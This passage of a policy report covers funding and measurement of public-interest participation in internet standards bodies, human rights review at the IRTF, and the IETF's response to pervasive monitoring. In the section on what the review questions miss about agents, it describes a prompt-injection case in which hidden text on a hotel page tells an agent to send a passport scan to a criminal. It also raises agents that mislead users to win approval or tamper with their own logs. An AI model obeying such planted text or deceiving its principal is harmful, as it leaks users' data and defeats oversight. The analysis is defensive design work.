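The survey may undercount people without employer support. Only a tenth of respondents named a waiver, whereas a fifth of everyone registered in Vienna eight months later had used one. Participation also takes personal time, which made up a third of all hours spent on the IETF in an earlier survey, APNIC's *The results of the first IETF Community Survey* (2021). Only 30% of respondents to that survey took part because their job required it, while 48% did so because their job allowed it. Two of the three most common reasons for leaving had to do with work, so a change of job can end someone's involvement.

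Company money also keeps meeting fees down. Cisco, for example, hosted the Vienna meeting. In its 2026 budget, the IETF expects $4.6 million in meeting revenue and $5.6 million in meeting expenses. Other money, including the Internet Society's annual contribution, covers the difference, so even a non-profit that pays the full fee is subsidized.

Companies also lend staff to standards bodies. Under W3C's Fellows program, an employee of a member organisation typically spends about 80% of their time working for W3C for 18 to 24 months while the employer keeps paying their salary. At the staff costs in the budget above, that contribution would be worth $187,500 to $250,000. A large company can easily afford this and gains an employee who knows how W3C works. A non-profit member could also send a fellow, but it would lose most of a specialist's time for up to two years.

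A former fellow and invited expert argues in UnlockOpen's *W3C doesn't help its invited experts. It should* that W3C could help pay its invited experts' costs. Raising each member's dues by $200 a year would bring in $90,000, which would cover many trips to meetings but only about half the cost of one full-time specialist.

### Grants, fellowships and public money

Foundations have paid for public-interest work in standards bodies for more than 25 years. CDT began its standards project in 2000 with support from the Ford Foundation, the Markle Foundation and the Open Society Institute. The funding allowed its staff to take part directly in the main internet bodies and to teach other advocates how the process worked. A foundation rarely has a product at stake in a protocol, so its grantees have more freedom than a company's employees do. But a foundation's priorities can change long before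 a working group finishes.

Fellowships spread money across more people. ARTICLE 19's Internet of Rights fellowship supported advocates who took part in bodies such as the IETF, and the Internet Society has paid for people from developing countries to attend IETF meetings. The IRTF, the IETF's research counterpart, offers travel grants to doctoral students and early-career academics from under-represented groups, and four people used them to attend the Vienna meeting. A fellowship is a good way to find out who likes this work, but it usually ends before the fellow has enough years of experience to be influential, so an employer has to fund the rest.

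US government money has paid for some of the engineering. The Open Technology Fund, which is funded through the US Agency for Global Media, supported work by Stephen Farrell and others to add Encrypted Client Hello to OpenSSL, a widely used security library. Encrypted Client Hello keeps anyone watching the network from seeing which website a person is visiting. In March 2025 the agency terminated the fund's grant, then withdrew the termination after the fund sued. Wider cuts to US foreign aid that year ended many other grants to digital-rights groups. Specialists who depend on such money can lose their salaries within weeks for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

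European public funding is more varied. The EU co-funds CADE, a four-year project that began in 2024. In it, DiploFoundation and eight other organisations help civil-society groups, especially in the global South, take part in internet governance and standards. CADE mainly trains people and maps the obstacles they face. Another EU project, StandICT, has given small grants to individual European experts for work in standards bodies, which suits someone who already has an employer. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for the upkeep of open-source software, including code that implements standards.

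EU law goes further for its own standards system. Regulation 1025/2012 allows the EU to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in European standardisation. ANEC represents consumers and the European Trade Union Confederation represents workers. Because the funding is set out in law, these organisations can keep staff on a subject for many years. But it covers only work in the official European bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and not participation in the IETF, W3C or the OpenID Foundation, where the agent drafts are.

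Universities support some of the most experienced independent participants, including Farrell at Trinity College Dublin and Perkins at Glasgow. An academic with a permanent post can stay in a group for decades and disagree with any company in it. But universities reward published papers more than reviews of other people's drafts, so few academics can make standards their main work.

The arrangements compare roughly as follows.

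| Funding | How long it lasts | Independence from industry | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grant | Usually a few years | High | A person or small team |
| Fellowship | Months to a year or two | High | Several people for a short time |
| US government grant | Uncertain since 2025 | High, but exposed to politics | Larger projects, including software |
| EU project | Up to about four years | High, within the project's aims | Many people, mostly training or small grants |
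| Support under EU law | As long as the law and budget last | High | A few organisations, official European bodies only |
| University post | Years or decades | Usually high | Scattered individuals |
| Company employer | As long as the business interest lasts | Low on the company's own products | Most participants |

No AI safety funder seems to have announced a grant for someone to work on agent protocols at the IETF, W3C or the OpenID Foundation. Among the nearest examples, Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, has supported work on AI safety standards through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, but that work concerned how developers should manage risk, not how agents prove their authority. Funders could still be supporting work on agent protocols through general grants to research organisations, and AI companies could pay for their safety staff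 to take part.

An AI safety funder would need to commit for longer than a typical one-year research grant. Employing the specialist in the budget for three years would cost about $537,000 with travel or $496,000 without it. By then, the specialist would have attended nine IETF meetings, still fewer than most respondents to the Prague survey had attended.

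## Measuring corporate dominance and civil-society influence

A funder who pays for such a specialist would want to know how much influence companies leave to others. People who say that companies "dominate" a standards body may mean that companies supply most of the attendees, or most of the authors and chairs. They may mean that a handful of firms supply far more of these people than all the others. Or they may mean that companies decide what the standards require, whoever attends or writes. Researchers have good data on attendance, authorship and concentration, especially at the IETF, which publishes its email, drafts and attendance lists. They know much less about who decides what the standards require, which matters most to a public-interest participant.

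### Who is present

In *Who shapes Web standards?*, Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025) counted the people whom organisations had signed up to W3C's groups in July 2024. Companies with more than 250 employees supplied 69% of the representatives of W3C members. This figure excludes smaller companies, so the total for business is higher. US-based organisations supplied 66% and Chinese ones 8%. Google had 693 people in the groups, about three times as many as Microsoft, which came second.

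The 69% figure is approximate because a language model sorted the organisations into sectors, and a manual check of 60 organisations found that it had classified 87% correctly. Sign-ups are also only a rough measure of activity, since a company can register dozens of employees who never speak, while a single editor may rewrite the specification every week. Xavier and colleagues accept that editing and chairing may matter too, but argue that having more participants still helps an employer, because its staff can coordinate across groups and make a position look more widely shared than it is.

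Outsiders cannot count the participants in some standards bodies. *Inclusive AI governance* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2023) draws on interviews with people working on standards for the EU's AI Act. Most experts on the responsible committee were company employees, but their names were generally not public, so interviewees were hard to find. Because the IETF is open about who participates, it looks worse than bodies that publish nothing.

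### Who writes and chairs

The fullest study of IETF authorship comes mainly from the University of Glasgow and Queen Mary University of London. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) analysed 8,711 RFCs and 2.4 million emails, with author details from 2001 onwards.

| Share of RFC authors | 2001 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 75% | 44% |
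| Europe | 17% | 40% |
| Asia | 6% | 14% |
| Academic affiliations | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| Ten most common affiliations | 25.6% | 35.4% |

Authorship spread across continents but became more concentrated among employers. Cisco accounted for about 12% of authors in 2020, Huawei 7.1% and Google 3.8%. Africa and South America accounted for about 0.5% each. The agenda for a 2025 meeting of the IRTF's group on standard-setting (*RASP*) lists a presentation by Karim Attoumani Mohamed of the Internet Society in Comoros on an attempt to quantify the barriers to African participation.

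The rise from 25.6% to 35.4% probably overstates the change. The ten affiliations appear to be a fixed list for the whole period, and that list includes Google, which had no authors in the data until 2006. The ten employers with the most authors in 2001 may have accounted for more than 25.6% of authors that year.

Missing affiliations and coarse categories can also distort the results. McQuistin and colleagues had an affiliation for only about 80% of authors. If independent authors leave that field blank more often, the reported corporate share is too high. The researchers classified any affiliation with "University", "Institute" or "College" in its name as academic, including that of NIST, a government agency. Civil society had no category, so a lawyer from a digital-rights group and an engineer from a small router company would both be counted as "other".

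Comparable figures for chairs by company are harder to produce because researchers must reconstruct who chaired each group from incomplete records. The evidence on how people become chairs is better. In *The Web We Weave*, Khare, Karan and colleagues studied IETF mailing lists from 2000 to 2019. They ranked participants by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others in the network of replies. In the year before they first became chairs, 87.5% of working-group chairs were already in the top 20%, and their influence usually grew afterwards. People who reached the top 10% stayed there for six or seven years on average, and later newcomers took longer to get there. A specialist on a three-year grant would probably leave before having a realistic chance of chairing a group.

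### A few firms or many

Xavier and colleagues measured concentration at W3C with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation has the same number of representatives and approaches 1 if one organisation has them all. The index was 0.68 in groups that require membership or an invitation and 0.44 in groups open to anyone. In the restricted groups, 20 of 397 organisations supplied half the representatives. Membership fees may explain some of the gap, because they discourage smaller organisations.

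Participation in W3C varies by topic more than these totals suggest. The largest companies put most of their people into browser technology, advertising and privacy. Digital credentials, which W3C's agent work draws on, attracted the most organisations of any topic but far fewer representatives than advertising and privacy, so smaller organisations have more influence there. For a non-profit deciding whether W3C is worth the membership fee, the make-up of the groups it would join matters more than Google's total.

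At the IETF, Khare and colleagues identified the 915 most influential draft authors of 2015–2019. Ten organisations employed 342 of them, or 37%, and Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper alone employed about 250. Meanwhile, the email network became less dependent on a few individuals. In 2000–2004, removing the most influential 5% of participants would have cut the largest connected group by more than half, but by 2015–2019 it would have taken 15%. Barnes, Karan and colleagues likewise found in *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) that the IETF's hierarchy was becoming more diffuse on its mailing lists. A firm can still hold its position in a more diffuse network by employing twenty moderately active people where it once relied on two very active ones.

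The Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure concentration in markets, gives more weight to the largest firms. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The July version of the WIMSE authentication draft had six authors from six firms: Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud division AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Each firm has a share of 1/6, so

H = 6 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.17

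At the agentproto session in Vienna, the eight people who presented the proposal came from five firms. Huawei had three, Cisco two, and Nokia, China Mobile and Alibaba one each, which gives

H = (3² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 8² = 16/64 = 0.25

The draft's score of 0.17 is the lowest possible for six authors, which means their affiliations are as evenly spread as they can be. Yet every author works for a company, and so did every presenter. Replacing Okta's author with someone from the ACLU could change the draft a good deal, but the index would stay at 0.17 because it measures only how evenly affiliations are spread, not what kind of organisations they are.

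The result also depends on how a researcher groups the firms. Defakto, Zscaler, Ping Identity and Okta all sell identity or security products. If they count as one bloc beside a cloud company and an AI company, the index rises to (4² + 1² + 1²)/6² = 0.50. Competitors can all benefit from a standard that creates demand for what they sell, even when they disagree about whose design it should use.

### What an affiliation leaves out

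All these measures rely on knowing who employs whom. *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, reports that the IETF's database had 282 variants of the name "Huawei" in May 2026. Careful cleaning can fix spelling, but the attendance list still won't show whether an independent consultant is representing a telecoms company, a government or nobody.

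Researchers often infer employers from email addresses, but this can leave gaps, as Kühlewind's request for the AUDIT session shows. Two of the three proponents gave Ericsson and Microsoft addresses, while Henk Birkholz used one ending in "ietf.contact", which shows no employer. The request also listed Yaroslav Rosomakho as proposed chair without an affiliation, so a researcher would need to find the authentication draft, which lists him under Zscaler, to connect him to a company. Doty (2021) described combining email domains with attendance records, GitHub profiles and draft authorship to fill such gaps at an IETF hackathon.

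Doty also raised the possibility that organisations use hiring to influence standards discussions. If a company recruits a respected editor, its share of authorship rises immediately, although the editor's views may not have changed. *The WebStand Project* (2010), an older study of W3C's mailing lists, found that every post from the company Software AG came from one person, who later founded another business. A count by company would therefore show Software AG's participation ending when that one person left.

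IETF participants are also supposed to speak for themselves rather than for their employers, and sometimes they visibly do. In Vienna, Suresh Krishnan promoted the agentproto charter and Altanai Bisht criticised it, but a count by employer would list both under Cisco.

BigBang is an open-source toolkit that makes it easier to study mailing lists in detail. Benthall (2021), in *Using complex systems analysis to identify organizational interventions*, proposed using it to study how organisations affect IETF groups. Researchers can also use it to compare participation, affiliation, gender and networks in other bodies, including 3GPP, which writes mobile-phone standards. Riccardo Nanni used it in a 2022 study of Chinese companies and the state at the IETF. He and two colleagues also used it to study standards for police interception of mobile communications. Both subjects required other methods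 as well, because email patterns alone cannot show what a government asked a company to do.

AI-written text may soon weaken these measures. A long email used to be some evidence that its sender had spent time on the subject. If software can write fifty such emails in an afternoon, message counts will be a poor measure of effort and an even worse measure of influence. The programme for the same IRTF group's July 2026 meeting, IRTF's *Agenda IETF126* (2026), listed talks on AI in standards participation and on the use of AI in IETF drafts.

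### Showing that someone changed a standard

Khare and colleagues came closest to measuring power over outcomes when they examined which of 11,632 drafts a working group adopted, which was about 17% of them. Drafts were more likely to be adopted if their most influential author was more central in the email network, but the effect was modest. A one-standard-deviation increase in that author's centrality raised the odds of adoption by about 18%, which would take a typical draft from a 17% chance to roughly 20%.

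Having an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper was also associated with a higher chance of adoption, and having one from China Mobile with a lower chance. Affiliation with Huawei had no statistically significant effect, even though only Cisco had more of the influential authors.

The full model, which includes the text of emails about each draft, could pick the adopted draft from a random pair (one adopted, one not) about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model therefore leaves a lot unexplained, and it cannot separate a company's power from its employees' skill, because firms such as Cisco hire experienced engineers, who probably write better drafts. Adoption also comes early, so a group may adopt a company's draft and then rewrite the part the company cared about most.

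To find out whether a public-interest participant changed a text, a researcher has to track specific wording from one version to the next. Kieran Sweeney's email about delegation steps outside OAuth would make a good small test. The AUDIT draft charter is on GitHub, which keeps dated versions, so a researcher could check whether wording about those steps appeared after the email, and then whether it remained in a final charter and a specification. The specification may take years. The median RFC published in 2020 had taken 1,170 days from first draft to publication, up from 469 in 2001.

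Matching words do not prove influence, since an editor may already have planned the change or heard the same request from a colleague. A requirement can also remain in the text but be weakened from MUST to SHOULD. Tracing works even less well when someone talks a group out of a bad idea, because the rejected idea leaves no text behind. A researcher who reads only the mailing list will also miss part of the discussion. McQuistin and colleagues found that the group behind QUIC, a protocol that now carries much web traffic, had moved most of its discussion to GitHub.

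Matched comparisons could deal with some of this. A researcher might pair drafts that had a public-interest reviewer with drafts that did not, matching them by working group, subject and authors' experience, and then compare how many in each group firmly require revocation. If 30% of the unreviewed drafts and 45% of the reviewed ones did, which would be a large effect, the researcher would need about 160 drafts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. But agent standards bodies will not produce that many for years. Reviewers also choose drafts that worry them, so the reviewed drafts may turn out worse on privacy even if every review helped.

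Interviews can reveal what the archives miss, such as why an editor accepted one suggestion and ignored another. The best-known work of this kind is by Corinne Cath, who wrote a 2021 Oxford doctoral thesis on human-rights advocacy in the IETF and later *Loud Men Talking Loudly* (2023), on exclusionary cultures in internet governance. Perkins and colleagues draw on Cath's research when they write that open participation does not remove every barrier. They add that influence also comes from reputation and from control over agendas and drafting. Attendance figures show none of this, since they count a person who is talked over the same as one who dominates the discussion.

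The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees also named the time required, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry voices as barriers for civil society. But the institute interviewed only a small number of people, and few civil-society participants in its workshop knew enough about European standards to contribute confidently. Interviewees may also exaggerate their own part in a success. The most convincing study would trace a specific piece of text and ask the editor, the proposer and an opponent separately why it was included. The human-rights reviews at the IRTF would be an obvious place to try this.

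### The case for letting implementers lead

Many engineers would reply that companies ought to dominate because they write and run the software. A standard protects people only if it is implemented, however many public-interest groups helped to draft it, and many RFCs are never widely deployed. At W3C, companies typically develop and implement a technology elsewhere before bringing it in for standardisation, according to research cited by Xavier and colleagues.

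The agentproto session gave this argument some support. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the protocols. The IETF minutes record Santosh Pallagatti asking why the people behind MCP and A2A, which already manage sessions at scale, would rebuild them on a new IETF protocol. Eliot Lear warned that an earlier framework RFC had arguably never been deployed. If the developers of existing agent products stay away, even a well-designed rule on revocation may never be used.

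McQuistin and colleagues studied what makes an RFC successful, using 155 RFCs that experts had labelled as deployed or not. RFCs were more likely to be deployed if they replaced an earlier version of a protocol or didn't require changes across the whole internet. Most author characteristics made no significant difference, including whether the authors came from different organisations and whether one was an academic. The evidence is weak because the sample is small and its RFCs date from 2011 or earlier, but it doesn't suggest that adding an outsider as an author makes a standard less likely to succeed.

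The implementers' argument is a good reason to include companies and take their objections about cost seriously, but it doesn't justify excluding everyone else. Suppose a draft required every hotel to stop accepting a revoked token within one minute. Hotels and software firms would pay for the extra checks, while most of the benefit would go to travellers whose agents had gone wrong. Implementers know the cost better than anyone, but they have less reason to measure the benefit. The show of hands in Vienna also suggests that company employees aren't necessarily implementers.

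Companies' power to ignore a standard also varies. Perkins and colleagues point out that regulation and procurement affect adoption, so a government that bought only agents with working revocation could make the requirement hard for companies to refuse. Without government support, a public-interest participant will usually need at least one willing implementer. Building a small working version of the proposed rule and measuring how much delay it adds to each request would give the group something more useful to discuss than participants' employers.

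## Human rights review of protocols at the IRTF

Public-interest participants have one systematic method for influencing protocols. They answer a standard list of questions about a draft and send the answers to its authors. The IRTF's Human Rights Protocol Considerations research group (HRPC) wrote the questions. Reviewers and authors argue on public mailing lists, and authors often log what they changed and why, so for at least one review, readers can trace which criticisms altered the text.

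### From a boat party to a research group

The idea for an IRTF research group on human rights came up at a boat party on the Bosphorus in 2014, during the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Istanbul. According to APC, the digital-rights network that held the party, Joana Varon, Niels ten Oever and Avri Doria were discussing a 2012 paper on human rights and internet protocols. They soon turned to whether the protocols themselves could protect or endanger people's rights. They had a proposed research group by January 2015, and the IRTF chartered it at the end of that year, with a focus on freedom of expression and assembly.

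As a research group, HRPC can advise working groups but cannot make them act on its findings. A proposed new charter states that HRPC does not set IETF policy.

### What a reviewer asks

*Research into Human Rights Protocol Considerations* (RFC 8280; ten Oever and Cath, 2017) contains HRPC's first list of questions for protocol designers. Ten Oever and Cath read existing RFCs, interviewed IETF participants and observed working groups to look for technical properties that affect rights. For instance, confidentiality supports privacy, and connectivity supports free expression. They then turned these properties into questions under 19 headings.

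The current list of review questions is in RFC 9620, *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (Grover and ten Oever, 2024). It has 21 headings, including new ones on intermediaries and on remedies for people who suffer harm. Under the censorship heading, a reviewer asks whether the design has choke points where someone could easily block traffic, and whether users can find out that access is restricted and why. Grover and ten Oever give the example of HTTP status code 451, which lets a website show that it is withholding a page for legal reasons.

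Besides working through the questions, a reviewer can use four other methods:

- reading the draft closely for effects that the list does not cover;
- interviewing its authors, members of the working group or other experts;
- interviewing people whom the protocol affects;
- testing software that already uses it.

Interviewing the authors also has a tactical benefit, because people are more likely to take up a review they have already discussed. Anyone can carry out a review at any stage, although Grover and ten Oever warn that reviews at last call rarely lead to large changes. They do not recommend particular designs and intend the answers only as a basis for discussion.

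A reviewer normally sends the result to the draft's authors and working group, with a copy to HRPC. IRTF's *Human Rights Reviews* suggests an opening paragraph explaining that the review is an individual contribution and expressing hope that the authors and the steering group will consider it. They have no duty to reply. IESG's *Results of IETF-conflict review for draft-irtf-hrpc-guidelines-21* reports that the steering group found no conflict between RFC 9620 and IETF work, which cleared the way for the RFC's publication.

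### A review that changed two sentences

The best-documented review concerns domain names. James Gould of Verisign, the company that runs .com, had drafted a way for a registry to require proof that a third party had checked a buyer's details, or the name itself, against local rules. The last version, *Verification Code Extension for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)* (Gould, 2019), still included as an example a check that the name "is not prohibited".

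Gurshabad Grover, then at the Centre for Internet and Society in India, reviewed the draft in September 2018 using RFC 8280. In *HR Review* (Grover, 2018), he argued that it would give the checking company power to censor and to discriminate, since the company could infer a buyer's religion or ethnicity by comparing names and addresses with other records. He added that a buyer might lose a domain name merely because the checker was slow or offline. Gould replied that the draft took no position on how anyone carried out the checks, which he called a "local matter", and denied that it would affect human rights.

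In December, Grover offered the working group two ready-made sections, one on privacy and one on human rights (*Privacy and HR considerations for draft-ietf-regext-verificationcode*, 2018). Gould's change log shows what happened to the main requests.

| Grover's request or objection | Result in the text |
|---|---|
| The checker must keep the buyer's data | Made optional in the next version; the last version has no storage rule |
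| Unclear what happens if the checker is late | A new sentence leaves this to the registry's policy |
| The checker cannot explain a rejection | No change |
| Sellers should have to tell buyers exactly what data they share | Not added |
| The draft should warn of censorship and discrimination | Not added |

According to the log, Grover prompted the first two changes, and another engineer, John Levine, was responsible for the final deletion of the storage rule. The first change was valuable because the earlier wording would have required every checker to keep people's personal data. The second only clarified that buyers had no guaranteed protection.

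Grover's proposed sections drew 35 replies. One engineer objected that they made it sound as if the IETF were giving abusive governments a new power. Andrew Newton argued that a government able to make a registry demand these codes could already make it delete names. Ten Oever answered that a standard makes such checks easier and more normal, so the draft should at least describe the risks. Newton thought debating whether a specification was a social norm would waste everyone's time, but ten Oever replied that the group was discussing a specific text.

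Gould's draft expired in July 2019 without becoming an RFC. Nothing in its change log links the expiry to the review, and Verisign already had production software that implemented the draft, so the review probably had little effect on people who buy domain names. But an objection to one sentence led to a change in the next version, while the two general sections led to a long argument and no text. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that reviewers should propose replacement wording for particular requirements where they can.

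### Three lines of criticism

The most basic criticism is that protocols are the wrong place to protect rights. *Requiem for a Dream* (Mueller and Badiei, 2019) argues that people secure human rights mainly through politics and institutions, and that advocates of rights-based design oversimplify how technology affects society. Cath and Floridi argue instead that standards bodies should build human rights principles into their designs.

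Newton's point about registries supports Mueller and Badiei, since a better protocol would not have stopped a government determined to remove a website. But a protocol's design can change how difficult abuse is and how many people it reaches. If every checking company has to store its customers' addresses, a government can later demand all of them at once, but if none stores them, the government has to collect them itself. Grover and ten Oever accept part of the criticism, writing that nobody can judge a protocol's effects from its design alone. HRPC's agenda for March 2019 also included a draft arguing that engineers cannot encode human rights in a system so that they survive in every social context.

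Many engineers had a more practical complaint about scope. The IRTF has a tacit rule that it does not do engineering, and some people in the IETF thought HRPC was breaking it. APC reported in 2019 that a separate review team, which shared some members with HRPC, was applying RFC 8280 to live drafts, to a "mixed reception". Some reviewers caused hard feelings by treating the RFC's questions as established best practice when they were still untested. CircleID's *Human Rights and Regular Internet Users* (2017) had complained of "true believers obsessing about a very narrow set of issues". The current guidelines partly address these complaints by covering subjects such as disability and language and by leaving design decisions to engineers.

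Some critics think reviewing drafts is too mild a response to corporate power. Ten Oever, who helped write both lists, argues in a summary published by the Ford Foundation that the internet is mostly private property, more like linked shopping malls than a public square. Ten Oever also writes that the culture of internet governance resists making the public interest a routine consideration. A reviewer can identify a company's advantage, as Grover did in noting that Verisign's patent contained details missing from its draft, but has no power over who writes the drafts or which products companies build from them. The guidelines can help a public-interest participant find a problem but do little to help that person win an argument against a large company.

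### HRPC in 2026

HRPC still meets regularly but publishes slowly. The slides for its July meeting, IRTF's *HRPC @ IETF 126 Vienna*, list two active drafts: a new one on intimate partner violence and one on freedom of association that needs revision. In March 2019, the group was already discussing whether the freedom of association draft was ready for publication. At the July 2025 meeting, Nick Doty said it had been "lingering" and might need more editors, according to IRTF minutes.

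A proposed charter change would rename the group Human Rights and Policy Considerations and widen its work to public policy, but it has not advanced since November 2023 (IRTF, *Human Rights Protocol Considerations*, 2023). Sofia Celi, a co-chair until earlier this year, is now listed as a former chair, leaving Mallory Knodel as the only chair listed.

Agents have barely featured in the group's meetings. The IRTF agendas for July 2025, November 2025, March 2026 and July 2026 list no talks on agent protocols. Speakers discussed internet shutdowns in Iran, Chinese censorship technology, child safety and the influence of large cloud companies, among other subjects. These are serious problems, and a volunteer group cannot cover everything, but nobody there seems to have taken responsibility for the agent drafts.

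An opening came in Vienna, when Tim Engelhardt of the UN human rights office asked for feedback on several subjects, including "Agentic AI". His slides, OHCHR's *Technical Standards and Human Rights* (2026), also described guidelines under discussion at the International Telecommunication Union, which are based partly on HRPC's two RFCs. Under the guidelines, standards writers would answer 15 screening questions before work starts, when a draft is available, and before adoption. If the union agrees, the questions will become a regular step in its process, which they have never been at the IETF.

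### A trial review of the agent authentication draft

To show what reviewers can find with the questions in RFC 9620, this section applies six of the RFC's headings to an agent standard, the WIMSE draft by Kasselman and colleagues. It uses the July text, which the working group may have changed since adopting it.

On anonymity, a reviewer asks whether identifiers are persistent and whether users can reset them without breaking anything. The draft requires one identifier per agent, and access decisions and audit records depend on it staying the same for as long as the agent's identity exists. A user who wanted a new identifier would apparently need a new agent. The reviewer could propose an exception that lets a single-user agent have a separate identifier for each service.

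The privacy question is what sensitive data the system logs and for how long. Operators must record the user, the service and the action, and must keep these records for as long as their own security policy requires, which could be indefinitely. The objection to this closely resembles the one that succeeded against Gould's storage rule. A similarly small change would address it, by adding a sentence that requires operators to set and publish a time limit.

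**Censorship.** Suppose a bank wrongly marks a woman's account as compromised and warns other companies. An airline and a hotel that subscribe to these warnings then reject her agent's requests. The draft requires a log entry giving the cause, but it does not require anyone to tell her. A reviewer could ask for a standard way to send her the reason. It should reach her through a separate channel, because an explanation sent to a hijacked agent might help the attacker.

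**Accessibility.** The draft recommends that users sign in with a phishing-resistant method, such as a passkey, and gives a phone notification as an example of how users might approve a request. Some people with disabilities may want an agent because they find screens and phones hard to use. A reviewer could ask for at least one secure approval method that needs neither a screen nor a phone.

On decentralisation, the guidelines ask whether a system can work without a single point of control. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues does reasonably well because it lets authorisation servers run by different organisations work together. However, one of those servers still makes the final decision about each request. A user who loses her account with the company that runs it could lose access to every service that relies on it, and the draft includes no way to appeal.

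**Remedy.** This heading covers whether a protocol can help people who have been harmed get redress without damaging everyone else's privacy. Grover and ten Oever think that tracing actions to individuals will usually fail this test, whereas AI safety researchers want to know who was responsible when an agent causes harm. The draft requires logs that name the user behind each agent, but it gives an injured third party no way to reach that user or the company that operates the agent. A compromise would be to tell anyone harmed which company operates the agent, and to identify the individual user only through a legal process.

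The trial therefore produces several requests short enough to email. Kasselman and colleagues could answer, much as Gould did, that the matter is local. They already leave access policies, compliance criteria and the translation of a task into permissions outside the draft's scope. That answer is weaker for log retention and identifiers, because the draft has rules on both.

### What the questions miss about agents

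RFC 9620 is mainly about threats from outside, such as a government watching traffic or a network operator blocking it. It largely assumes that the software at the user's end acts in the user's interest. An AI agent may fail to do so because its model pursues the wrong goal or because someone has manipulated it.

Suppose a hotel's web page contains hidden text that tells a traveller's agent to send her passport scan to a criminal's server. The agent opens an encrypted connection, proves its identity and delivers the file intact. A reviewer could give good answers to the questions on confidentiality, authenticity and integrity, and the criminal would still have the scan. The reviewer might catch the problem when answering two broader questions, about related attacks that a draft treats as out of scope and about any negative consequences for individuals or society, but would need to know about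 this kind of attack already.

An agent-safety checklist would start from the possibility that the agent acts against its principal. The table lists six questions the checklist could include, with answers based on the July text of the WIMSE draft.

| Question | Answer in the July text |
|---|---|
| If the agent attempts something its principal did not want, what outside the agent can block it? | The authorisation server and the service check permissions, but nobody has to check them against the original instruction |
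| Can the agent influence the records that people use to judge it? | Logs must be tamper-evident, but no independent party has to keep them |
| Can the agent win approval by describing an action misleadingly? | A click in the agent's own window is not enough, but there is no rule on who writes the description |
| How quickly can the principal stop the agent and all its sub-agents? | No time limit, and services need not subscribe to warnings |
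| Which actions need a delay or extra approval because nobody can undo them? | The authorisation server may ask for confirmation, but the draft has no category for irreversible actions |
| Whom can a stranger contact if the agent is causing harm? | No contact field |

The draft takes misbehaving agents into account by keeping credentials away from the language model and recommending that operators look for unexpected sequences of actions. Its weakest answer concerns the wording of approvals. If an agent asks its user to approve "hotel payment, $300" without mentioning that the booking is non-refundable, she may agree to something she would have refused. Requiring the service, rather than the agent, to supply the description would reduce this risk, though a dishonest hotel could still mislead her.

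Safety researchers could start using such a list immediately, since HRPC's reviewers needed no permission to send comments to working groups. Waiting for a published version would be a mistake, because HRPC took almost two years from its charter to publish RFC 8280 and nearly seven more to publish the revision. Agent developers may settle on their designs in that time. It would also be wise to test the questions on a few drafts with their authors' help before presenting them as best practice, because some early human rights reviews caused resentment.

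## How the IETF turned against pervasive monitoring after 2013

People who write IETF drafts can ignore a human rights review, but since 2014 an IETF rule has required them to be able to explain, if asked, how they considered pervasive monitoring. Pervasive monitoring is the indiscriminate, very large-scale collection of people's messages or of data about those messages. The IETF published the rule eleven months after the leaks that prompted it, which is fast for the organization.

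### From the Snowden leaks to a rule

On 6 June 2013 the *Guardian* began publishing stories about documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The stories described secret court orders, taps on communications lines and bulk collection of data on who contacted whom. Stephen Farrell, then one of the IETF's two security area directors, recalls in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues, 2023) that engineers already knew such surveillance was possible, but its scale alarmed them.

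The IETF met in Berlin that July. Ermert (2013), in *IETF – Berlin meeting did not overlook mass surveillance*, reports that the first four days ran much as usual. But Farrell writes that participants concluded in informal meetings there that they needed to do more. In August the IETF opened a mailing list for proposals.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, who had read some of the documents, spoke at the technical plenary in Vancouver in November. The organisers then asked attendees to hum for or against five statements, a traditional IETF way of gauging opinion. Russ Housley recorded the results in *IETF88 Technical Plenary hums* (2013).

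| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| The IETF is willing to respond to the surveillance attack | Overwhelming yes, no audible opposition |
| Pervasive surveillance is an attack that standards must take into account | Very strong yes, no audible opposition |
| The IETF should include encryption where practical, even without authentication | Strong yes, no audible opposition |
| It should aim for end-to-end encryption even when equipment in the network sits in the path | Mixed, more yes than no |
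| It should create secure alternatives to popular insecure protocols | Mostly yes, some no |

The first statement already called surveillance an attack, though participants weren't asked to decide that until the second. Some complained about the wording, and one of the two people who had conferred on stage about the questions conceded on the *Hum theatre* thread (2013) that the wording could have been more neutral. The hums are still good evidence that few people in the room opposed a response. The fourth result was an early sign of trouble with companies whose equipment reads traffic as it crosses a network.

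The IETF's architecture board and the W3C held a workshop in London just before the March 2014 IETF meeting. More than 150 people wanted to attend, but there was room for only 100, according to Farrell, Wenning and colleagues (2015), in *Report from the Strengthening the Internet (STRINT) Workshop*. The organisers started from the position that pervasive monitoring was an attack, so participants could spend the two days on remedies. They also left court-ordered surveillance of individual suspects out of scope, which avoided the hardest argument with governments.

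One group at the workshop discussed whether it was enough for standards to require products to include encryption. Users might never switch it on, so the group favoured a new rule requiring security features to be on by default. Farrell, Wenning and colleagues also mention the stricter option of making these features impossible to turn off, which they expected companies that inspect traffic to resist.

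Meanwhile, Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig were writing the rule. The final round of comments drew more than 1,000 emails. Most people agreed with the message, but some objected to making it part of the IETF's official process. The rule appeared in May 2014 as RFC 7258, a "Best Current Practice", the IETF's label for agreed guidance.

### What authors have to answer

In *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) use "attack" in a technical sense, to mean behaviour that subverts the intent of the communicating parties without their agreement. The attacker's motive makes no difference. A spy agency, an advertising company and a criminal can all use the same techniques, so a protocol cannot block one and allow another.

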